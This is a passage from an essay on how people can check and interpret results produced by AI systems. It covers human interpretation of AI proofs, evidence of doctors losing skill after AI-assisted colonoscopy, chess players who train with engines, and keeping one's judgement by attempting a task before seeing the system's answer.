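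The story is written as a journal editorial defending this work. Critics compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel tools. The editorial replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge, and that people might notice uses that metahumans would overlook because they don't share human concerns. It also reports that experiments confirmed one scholar's reading of some metahuman genetics papers, which were ten years old by then.

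Mathematicians have begun this kind of work on Alpöge's proof, which Rubinstein is trying to turn into a guide for human readers. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine scientists learning from an alien species that already knows everything they hoped to discover, and suggest that the learning might take generations. Hullman quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that success in mathematics depends on whether the work helps people think more clearly. By that standard, interpretation is valuable even after a program has confirmed the result.

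Interpretation is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a result, because it takes so long. An interpreter can also produce a convincing account of the wrong argument, as the mismatch between OpenAI's written proof about fluid flow and its Lean version showed. Chiang's experiments avoid this problem by testing the interpretation's predictions. A mathematician could do something similar by using her understanding of a proof to prove a new theorem and having Lean check it.

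### Losing the ability to check

All the rules so far depend on someone who can still recognise good work. Mollick worries that each time people hand a task to an AI, they lose a chance to develop the judgement needed to evaluate its output. Saunders makes much the same point about scholars, who learned to judge arguments largely by building their own and finding where they failed.

There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can weaken the skills people need to check it. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the system before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients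 before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the meantime, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, the doctors became worse at finding growths themselves, which is the skill they would need to catch those the system misses.

By contrast, Kempes and Krakauer report that chess grandmasters study with engines and have improved their own play, even though engines have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. A grandmaster still has to choose her own moves in tournaments, so she keeps practising without help and sees how well she did. A doctor who has AI switched on in most examinations gets much less of this practice.

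How people use a system may therefore matter more than whether they use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) on creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave feedback on what they had written. Experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft, because they stayed too close to it. The experiment measured the quality of the work, not the writers' later skill, but it supports trying a task before looking at the system's answer.

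A team can build that habit into its random checks by having the clerk judge one invoice in every 20 before she sees the system's answer. This helps her keep some of her skill, and the system's answer can't influence her verdict on those invoices. If someone later establishes which of them were genuine, she will also have the two accuracy figures she needs to decide when to defer.
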